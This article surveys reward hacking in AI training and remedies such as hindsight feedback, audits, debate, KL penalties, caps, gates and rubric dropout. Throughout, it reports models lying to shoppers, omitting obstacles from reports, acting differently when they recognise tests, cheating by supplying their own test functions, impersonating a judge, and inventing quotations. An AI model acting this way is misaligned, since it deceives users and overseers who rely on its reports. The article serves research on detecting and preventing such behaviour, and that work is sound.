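Training could easily create an incentive to leave out obstacles. If an evaluator reads only the final report, a report that doesn't mention the missing file may look like a complete success, just as the agent in the CUDA task gained by suppressing error messages. But neither OpenAI's announcement nor the quoted parts of the system card give a cause. Another possible cause is training that rewards brevity, since OpenAI advertises the new models as needing fewer output tokens and writing with less filler. Such training could remove bad news along with the filler, even if no evaluator preferred reports without bad news.

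The models often don't report obstacles unprompted, but additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A lack of ability is therefore an unlikely explanation. It remains unclear whether the reward favoured silence or gave no credit for disclosure. OpenAI could investigate this by measuring the omissions at several stages of training and checking which reward was in use when they increased.

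The tests may also understate the problem. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. If the model reports obstacles more faithfully when it recognises a test, users will encounter more omissions than OpenAI measured.

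## Can better observation of outcomes correct the distortion?

If an evaluator approves a report because it doesn't mention that a file is missing, the most direct remedy is to let the evaluator find out about the file. Belief-aware reward learning and stronger rubric verifiers make better use of what an evaluator can already see. Developers can also give the evaluator more information by waiting for the outcome, simulating it, checking a sample of cases thoroughly, or having another AI model point out errors.

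### Judging advice after its consequences

A shopper who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess whether the television will be any good, and most of the information behind that guess came from the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by raising false hopes. *RLHS* proposes showing evaluators what happens next before they give feedback. It contrasts two ways of valuing a conversation:

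$$\text{foresight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]\qquad\qquad\text{hindsight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim m}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, including what the television can do, and *z* is the user's state of mind after the conversation. *U*(*s*, *z*) is how well things turn out on average if the user acts on *z* when the world is in state *s*. Foresight averages *U* over the user's belief *b*, which the chatbot has influenced. Hindsight averages *U* over the forecast *m* of a world model that has no access to the conversation. The chatbot's advice affects the hindsight average only through what the user decides to do.

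Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and the only television in the shop lacks it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot says the television has 8K, the customer buys it, expecting a value of 1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer does not buy it. With immediate feedback, the chatbot therefore scores higher by lying (1 rather than 0), but if feedback comes after the customer has switched the television on, it scores higher by telling the truth (0 rather than −1).

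Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people make bad purchases for training is hard to defend, so the method uses a language model to simulate the outcome. An imperfect simulation can still discourage lying. If it wrongly gives the television 8K resolution one time in five, the lie earns an average reward of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, and making the lie more persuasive doesn't increase that reward. But if the simulation is wrong 60 per cent of the time, the lie earns 0.2 on average and training reinforces it. Because the simulation is independent of the conversation, the chatbot isn't rewarded for distorting the forecast, but it can still steer customers toward products that the simulation overrates.

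The simulation must also run far enough ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the evaluator sees *N* steps, the estimated difference in value between two policies can be wrong by up to γ<sup>*N*+1</sup>/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, the maximum error is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

### Shopping, restaurants and online courses

The experiments covered a shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as chatbots. The chatbot could see a table with the prices and eight features of three options, with some features marked as unspecified. The user had a requirement and had to ask the chatbot about the features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the users and the outcomes and compared conversations, which produced 10,000 training comparisons for each setting.

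Utility was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the choice did not meet the requirement. For a suitable choice, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A user who paid $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000 would score 0.67.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose and utility fell during training in all three settings. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot against a reward model, and DPO stands for direct preference optimisation.

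| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero. On average, they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes.

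Training in the shop also affected honesty on other tasks. On a group of hallucination tests, the original Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback averaged 0.43, and the version trained with hindsight averaged 0.50.

The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots. The participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep the product.

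| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. But the participants tested chatbots that had already been trained on feedback from simulated users.

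Hindsight addresses outcomes that arrive late and misjudgements that the agent has caused. It fails when nobody can predict the outcome. It is easy to check whether a television meets a stated requirement, but hard to predict whether a change to a program will cause trouble in a year. Hindsight can also be one-sided. People who bought nothing in this study received no further information, so their second ratings could not reflect that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

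### Checking a random sample

Some outcomes are observable now but cost too much to check every time. Let *x* be the value of such an outcome for one answer. A developer can check, or audit, each answer with probability *p* and add this to its reward:

$$\hat x=\begin{cases}x/p & \text{with probability } p\\[2pt] 0 & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

The average is *p* × *x*/*p* = *x*, so the hidden outcome gets its full reward weight however rare audits are. The cost is noise:

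$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat x)=p\left(\frac{x}{p}\right)^2-x^2=\frac{1-p}{p}\,x^2$$

If *p* is 0.05, the added variance is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times *x*². If *p* is 0.25, it is 3 times *x*². To tell an answer with *x* = 1 from one with *x* = 0, when the difference must be twice its standard error, an agent at *p* = 0.05 needs 4 × 19 = 76 scores of each answer, of which only about four involve an audit. Rare audits therefore add more to training time than to the auditors' workload.

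The correction works only if the agent cannot tell which cases the developer will audit. With *x* = 1 and *p* = 0.05, an agent that produced the outcome only under audit would earn 20 in one case out of 20. Its average would be 1, the same as for an agent that always produced the outcome. Developers can prevent this by choosing the cases after the agent has finished, unless the audit needs preparation that the agent can see. The audits must also be accurate, because the average reward won't reflect a kind of defect that auditors consistently miss.

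*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method relying only on training records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers. Suppose a verifier accepts two answers and one of them is wrong. The rewards and all other training records would be the same if the other answer were the wrong one. Developers therefore need some outside check to get that guarantee.

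Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace a string of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The researchers then used audits to lower the probability of known errors without slowing the rise in acceptance. The share of correct answers rose to 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter of them.

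### Which answers to audit

Random audits can fail when the penalty is too small for the audit rate. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to write programs. The model could cheat by supplying its own testing function, and about a quarter of its answers were cheats at the start. Correct programs and successful cheats both earned 3.5, while programs that failed their tests earned 0.5. The researchers audited a third of the passing programs and gave any cheat they caught −2.5.

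With random audits, a cheat still earned an average reward of ⅔ × 3.5 − ⅓ × 2.5 = 1.5, three times the reward for an honest failure. In the last ten of 40 training steps, cheats made up 46 to 56 per cent of answers, compared with 53 per cent without audits.

Li and colleagues got much better results by first auditing the groups in which the fewest answers passed. Under GRPO, a passing answer has a larger advantage when fewer other answers in its group pass. In a group of 16, the advantage is 3.75 if one answer passes and 0.97 if eight do. An undetected cheat therefore influences the model most when few other answers pass. With this auditing order, cheating almost disappeared within about ten steps, and the researchers needed about half as many audits. When they could audit only a tenth of the passing programs, however, more than 40 per cent of answers late in training were still cheats.

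Dividing by the audit probability also stopped the cheating in the other task, a set of arithmetic puzzles. But at the same audit budget, models trained this way ended 6 to 12 points less accurate on new puzzles than models trained with targeted audits. Models trained with every passing answer audited were within about two points of those trained with targeted audits, which suggests that much of the loss came from noise.

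The division caused a different problem when GRPO also divided by the group's standard deviation. One very large penalty then raises the standard deviation so much that every other answer in the group, including uncaught cheats, gets nearly the same positive advantage. In a single run of this kind, 19 per cent of late answers were cheats.

Audits are useful when outcomes take a lot of resources to record, and a careful audit can also correct a hurried evaluator's misjudgements. Audits can't help when nobody could observe the outcome even with unlimited resources. In both of these tasks, the audit was a reliable program that needed few enough resources to run on everything. The researchers have not tested a resource-intensive or fallible audit.

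### Dividing a budget between cheap and costly evaluation

Much of the noise in random audits comes from treating every unaudited answer as if its hidden outcome were worth zero. A cheap guess *g* is usually closer. The developer can use the guess everywhere and let audits correct it:

$$\hat x=g+\frac{A}{p}\,(x-g)$$

where *A* is 1 if an audit takes place and 0 otherwise. The average is still *x*, and the added variance is now (*x* − *g*)²(1 − *p*)/*p*. If *x* is 1 and the guess is 0.8, auditing one answer in 20 adds a variance of 0.76 instead of 19. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes of a closely related estimator, a biased guess does not bias the result.

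Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use this formula to estimate a model's average quality and work out how often to pay for the better rating. If the cheap rating costs *c<sub>g</sub>* and the costly one *c<sub>x</sub>*, the best fixed rate is

$$p=\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_x}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-g)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(x)-\mathbb{E}[(x-g)^2]}}$$

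Suppose half of all answers are good, so that Var(*x*) is 0.25, and a cheap judge is wrong about 5 per cent of them at a hundredth of an expert's price. The best rate of consulting the expert is then √(0.01 × 0.05/0.20), or 5 per cent. The developer gets the same precision for 29 per cent of what expert ratings alone would cost. If the cheap judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the best rate rises to 20 per cent and the cost to 88 per cent. If the judge is even worse, it soon becomes best to pay for the expert every time.

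Costs fall further if the developer audits more often where the cheap judge is likely to be wrong. According to *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), estimates from uniform audits can be many times noisier than estimates from audits aimed at uncertain cases. But this requires a judge that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on questions from Chatbot Arena. They used a small model as the cheap judge and repeated verdicts from a larger model as the expensive standard. Targeted sampling needed about 40 per cent of the usual budget, but it was only slightly better than sampling at a fixed rate, because the small model's confidence varied little.

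Estimating an average is easier than training, because errors in single ratings cancel out before anyone uses the result. *MemReward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with true rewards for 20 per cent of the cases and predicted rewards for the rest. The model reached 96.6 per cent of the score it achieved with true rewards throughout, and scored 5.38 points higher than when trained on the partial labels alone. But when the researchers flipped half of the predictions at random, so that the predictions carried no information, the score fell by only 1.01 points, which means accurate prediction explains little of the gain.

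Mixed evaluation addresses the same expensive outcomes as audits do, and it depends just as much on the costly rating being right.

### AI assistance for human evaluators

When evaluators can see an answer but misjudge it, an AI assistant might point out what they missed. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that an assistant made people more accurate at checking the facts in AI-written text. People relied too heavily on the assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

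An assistant can make evaluators more accurate overall but worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose an assistant judges 100 answers and is right about 80 of them. On their own, evaluators judge 56 of those 80 correctly and 12 of the other 20, or 68 in all. When they see the assistant's verdicts, they judge 72 of the 80 correctly but only 6 of the other 20. Their accuracy rises to 78 per cent, but they catch half as many of the assistant's mistakes. An agent trained on their judgements would gain from making the errors that the assistant overlooks.

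In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied 35,613 judgements by 416 people. They found that people corrected the AI's errors less often with the kinds of assistance they tested, even when overall accuracy rose. Combining separate human and AI judgements was, on average, little more accurate than using the better of the two alone. Jain and colleagues had found a clear benefit from combining ratings according to the AI's confidence, but they tested only fact-checking, whereas Shi and colleagues used eight datasets from six domains.

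Letting the evaluator do more research may not help either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was usually but not always right. In one study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, though not overall.

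### Critics and debates

In a debate, two AI models defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this method on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change too small to be meaningful.

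AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They added a critic that could agree or disagree with a proposed answer to a programming or logic problem. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. A single critique, without rebuttals, gave most of the benefit.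 Five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

These experiments kept the models fixed, but in training both the agent and the critic adapt to the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary training, the judge read a solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In debate training, the same model also learned to write critiques of solutions. If a share *r* of the judge's verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of *r* and the critic received 1 − *r*.

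Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them by 30 per cent of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before for much longer, and the model's accuracy held. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when rewarded by an answer key, so adding the critic closed 45 per cent of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

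The critic has its own proxy reward, and it also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. Such a limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, although Elasky and colleagues had found rebuttals unnecessary with fixed models.

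AI assistance helps correct misjudged outcomes and makes others easier to check. It fails when the judge defers to the assistant or when the assistant overlooks the same errors as the agent. It also cannot supply an outcome that nobody recorded. For example, an AI critic can find a mistake in a line of algebra, but it can't tell from a call-centre transcript whether the caller's problem stayed solved.

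## Can the reward be redesigned when the outcome stays hidden?

Developers who can't observe the outcome can still train less hard on the reward they have, combine its parts differently, or have the agent treat it as uncertain. Similarly, a call centre that never learns whether callers' problems stayed solved can still choose how strongly to reward short calls. None of these methods supplies the missing information, so each relies on some assumption about what the reward leaves out.

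### Giving the reward less influence

In Wang and Huang's model, λ is the reward's share of the assistant's motivation. When λ was 0.8, the assistant rewarded only for presentation put 96 per cent of its effort there, and its work was worth 1.18. If developers reduce λ to 0.4, the behavioural weights become 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1 for presentation and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for accuracy. Effort divides in proportion to the squares of these weights, 1 to 0.36, so presentation gets 74 per cent and accuracy 26 per cent. The value of the work rises to 1.37, 3 per cent below the best possible.

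By this reasoning, λ should be zero if the rest of the agent's motivation already matches the true objective, as the model assumes. This is the argument for flat pay. But if the assistant starts with a weight of only 0.2 on presentation, and so writes accurate answers that are hard to follow, the reward usefully teaches it to write more clearly.

| λ | Effort on presentation, balanced start | Value | Effort on presentation, start at 0.2 | Value |
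|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 1.18 | 95% | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 74% | 1.37 | 43% | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.41 | 9% | 1.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.41 | 4% | 1.18 |

For the second assistant, the best λ is about 0.44. Cutting it from 0.4 to 0.1 loses 11 per cent of the value, because presentation matters too and the assistant neglects it without the reward. Developers can't set λ directly, but a stronger KL penalty or a shorter training run has an effect similar to lowering it.

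### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

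The gold score rose at first and later fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score follows

$$\text{best-of-}N:\; d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the strength of the KL penalty). The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and the second at *d* = *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, best-of-*N* selection peaks at *d* = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and the whole gain is gone at *d* = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula using data up to *N* = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

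Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores, but a KL penalty did not. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would have, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results, finding that the reinforcement learning curve also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Models with fewer parameters or a smaller KL budget also relied more on simple features such as length, so an agent under a tight limit on optimisation may learn mainly the salient features.

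Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the limit should depend on the amount of data. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, *M*. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. In the experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √log *M* fitted the best achievable gain very well, although log *M* fitted almost as well. Returns diminish quickly, since the 500-fold increase across that range raises √log *M* by only 40 per cent.

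In both studies the gold model supplied the labels and also defined good work, so the smaller reward models learned the labels imperfectly, but the labels left out nothing that counted as good work. If human evaluators never see accuracy, more comparisons only teach the reward model their taste in presentation more precisely, and a larger KL allowance could then do harm. The true curve may not rise even at first, since an assistant that begins with the even split gets worse from the first step of training on presentation.

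### What a KL penalty holds back

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) restates the result that, with a reward of 1 or 0 and a KL penalty of strength β, training to the optimum raises the log-odds of earning the reward by 1/β. Suppose a model can't solve a problem honestly, but one in 1,000 of its answers fools the verifier. Training raises the share of such answers to 0.7 per cent if β is 0.5, and to 96 per cent if β is 0.1. A correct answer that started out equally rare would increase by the same amount, so the penalty limits real improvement as much as it limits tricks.

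*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on school mathematics problems. One reward came from a small language model that was given the correct answer and judged the work. The other came from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. The table shows accuracy on new problems.

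| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, AI judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, AI judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rules | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, rules | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

Without a KL penalty, models learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. Adding the penalty fixed this for the larger model, but it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points under the more reliable rules. In a separate instruction-following experiment, the researchers stopped every run early, and the KL penalty still raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found, and it suggests that a penalty can sometimes do more than early stopping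 alone.

The last column shows the researchers' own method, which penalises the size of the reward's gradient. This steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when the model's parameters change slightly. The reasoning is that exploits tend to be narrow. For example, one odd string of brackets earns a high score, but a slightly different string doesn't. The method also shifted the smaller model trained on rules away from the easy formatting reward and towards correct answers. But an evaluator's bias towards confident answers isn't narrow, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a broad mistake.

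A KL penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows this for rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*². The untrained model then produces an error above 10,000 once in 100 million answers. A policy that gives such answers one time in 1,000 raises its average reward by at least 10 without improving its other answers, yet its KL divergence from the untrained model is only about 0.01.

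If errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty can raise true value without limit. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed, but they doubt that errors are independent in practice. Capping the reward removes the heavy-tail problem.

### When to stop

Early stopping works only if there is some way to tell that the agent has passed its peak. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model in which the proxy reward is 1 − *e*<sup>−θ</sup> and the true value is lower by 0.15θ, where θ grows during training. True value peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the proxy keeps rising. Over 400 simulated runs, the average true value was 0.560 when training stopped once true value no longer improved, compared with 0.547 when it stopped once the proxy no longer improved.

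The difference is small because this proxy levels off soon after the true peak. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, however, the weak verifier's score was highest at or near the end of training, long after quality had begun to fall. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a study of image generators, notes that early stopping can leave a model undertrained and that a heavy KL penalty slows progress on both the true measure and the proxy.

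### Capping a visible dimension

A cap limits the reward for only one dimension. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the reward for presentation is capped at 0.71, its level under the even split. More effort on presentation then earns nothing, and the assistant spends the rest of its effort on accuracy because a fifth of its motivation still comes from the true objective. The result is the even split, worth 1.41. If the developers set the cap too high, at 0.9, the value falls to 1.34. If λ were 1, the assistant would have no reason to spend its spare effort on accuracy or anything else.

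*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to rewards that combine several reward models. Each component stops being a useful guide past a certain threshold, and these thresholds shift when the components are correlated. The method adjusts the components' weights during training to keep each component from exceeding its threshold, and the paper reports better evaluation results.

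Finding the thresholds for a cap requires a measure of true quality, though perhaps only in a preliminary study. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes finding them by training agents on the reward without a KL penalty, plotting their scores against a gold model's, and taking the most cautious of several estimates. A company could pay experts to check a few hundred answers, find the length at which further text stops helping, and cap the reward at that length.

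*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proposes normalising each reward component separately, then reducing the influence of those already close to their maximum. This shifts training away from easy components, but only towards others that the reward already includes.

### Minimum standards in place of sums

A weighted sum lets success on one criterion offset failure on another. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion with a weight of 1 and four additional criteria with weights of 0.5 each. An answer that meets only the four additional criteria scores 2 out of 3, while a better answer that meets the essential criterion and one other scores only 1.5.

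One alternative is to maximise the main reward subject to a minimum for each of the others:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{main}}]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}[R_j]\ge b_j\ \text{ for each } j$$

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training that sets minimum average scores for requirements such as safety. Because the minimums apply to averages, some answers can badly violate a safety requirement even when the average meets it. A gate is stricter because it gives zero reward to any answer that fails the requirement.

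Robust Rubric Rewards, which Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, combines a gate with more careful checking. They developed it for questions about images, such as reading a chart or counting objects. It works as follows:

1. Several AI models draft criteria for each question, and a further step merges them. Each criterion is either essential or additional.
2. If a program can check a criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. Otherwise, a language model gives 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither model sees the image, so neither can solve the problem itself and credit the answer with its own solution.
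3. The method rescales the scores within each group of answers.
4. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, unless the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or falls short of full marks on two or more. In those cases it is zero. Endless repetition and mixing languages also bring the reward to zero.

The baseline used the same three sets of training questions but rewarded only verified final answers. Before training, a model with 30 billion parameters averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. On the three training sets, the baseline raised this average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and Robust Rubric Rewards raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. For both methods, the researchers reported the saved version that scored best on those same benchmarks, so the figures already include a form of early stopping. On many of the benchmarks, the baseline later levelled off or declined, while the rubric-trained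 model usually held its level for longer.

To test the checking separately, the researchers wrote 1,000 answers that deserved no credit, including some designed to deceive the checker. When a language model did all the checking without the program, the share of deceptive answers wrongly given credit rose from 18.0 to 21.2 per cent. When the extracting model could see the correct value, the share rose to 22.4 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the difference.

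The comparison with the baseline doesn't show how much the gate contributes. Verma (2026), a practitioner, offers some support for gates in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which recommends making the reward conditional on correctness once an agent starts to exploit a sum of several rewards. Verma also lists normalising each component separately among the ideas that failed.

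If every answer in a group fails the essential criterion, a gate gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A gate also increases the effect of any mistake in checking that criterion. And it can't enforce a standard that nobody wrote down or that the evaluator can't check.

### Are prohibitions easier to specify?

Most rubrics give credit for content, so an agent gains by saying more. Penalties for errors change this. Suppose one more claim has probability *m* of meeting a criterion worth *r* and probability *f* of being false. The evaluator catches a share *c* of false claims and deducts *k* for each. Adding the claim pays if

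$$m\,r>c\,f\,k$$

With *m* at 0.3, *f* at 0.1 and *r* at 1, the agent always gains by adding the claim when there is no penalty. If the evaluator catches every false claim, a penalty of 4 is enough to deter the agent, because the expected penalty of 0.4 exceeds the gain of 0.3. If the evaluator catches half, the penalty must exceed 6. If the evaluator catches none, no penalty is large enough.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that training should rely much more on prohibitions. Which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they already know and how many qualities trade off against each other, so no finite set of comparisons captures it. Models end up learning surface signs such as agreement with the user. But an error can be checked on its own, since "Paris is the capital of Germany" is false no matter who asks. Each new prohibition also rules out more bad answers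 without readmitting old ones, until most remaining answers are acceptable.

This position paper reports no experiments of its own, but it cites experiments on a method that makes wrong mathematical reasoning less likely without ever rewarding correct reasoning. The method matched standard methods on two benchmarks. This is the most favourable case for prohibitions, because a program can identify the wrong answers and the model is already fairly good at mathematics.

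Harmful omissions are much harder to prohibit than false statements. A medical answer can leave out a dangerous drug interaction without containing a false sentence. The rubric's writer can forbid that omission only after thinking of the interaction, which takes the same knowledge as requiring the answer to mention it. A general rule against leaving out anything the patient needs would cover every case, but a judge could apply it only by knowing what the patient needs. An empty answer breaks no rule against false statements, so prohibitions alone may teach an agent to say very little. Cheng accepts part of this argument and would keep learned preferences for qualities such as helpfulness and tone.

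Prohibitions are also easier to state than to enforce. Checking a single answer against "Make no false claims" can take an afternoon, and an evaluator who cannot judge accuracy can't reliably penalise errors or reward their absence. Where errors are visible, though, the case for penalties is good, because the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed gave them so little weight. Yang and colleagues note that writing such criteria adds to the cost of a rubric.

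### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout (Yang and colleagues, August 2026) keeps the rubric unchanged but varies which parts count. The method addresses a weakness of fixed rubrics. If thousands of them include "well organised", an agent that opens every answer with a tidy list earns that credit every time, whatever the list contains.

At each training step, the method randomly removes a share *f* of a question's criteria, keeping at least three, and computes the usual weighted score from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to the question on the same criteria so that their scores are comparable, then draws a new selection at the next step. Tests always use the full rubric.

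On average this leaves the direction of training unchanged, but it adds noise, and some answers suffer more from the noise than others. Let δ<sub>k</sub> be how far an answer exceeds its group's average on criterion *k*, and *r<sub>k</sub>* the weight of that criterion. If each criterion drops out independently, the answer's lead over the group has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k r_k\delta_k\qquad\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k r_k^2\delta_k^2$$

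Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points under the full rubric, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth a point each. With *f* at 0.5, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Noise slows learning, so the agent should learn a trick that satisfies one criterion more slowly than it learns a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

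The baseline was ordinary training on the full rubric. The table shows the stronger judge's average score on questions from other collections, late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Model size (parameters) | Subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
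| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, but dropout never did worse than the baseline here and usually did better. Removing 60 per cent of the criteria was slightly harmful in medicine with the largest model. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most, as another method does, lowered the score to 27.0, below the score from ordinary training.

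Dropout slows the decline but raises the peak only slightly. In science, the largest model's score peaked at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half the criteria dropped, then fell in both runs. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have beaten the late average of either dropout run by about 10 points. But finding that peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge, while dropout requires no extra judging.

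Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the effect of dropout. If three criteria reward much the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are absent together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so in this example all three would be absent half the time. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at every model size.

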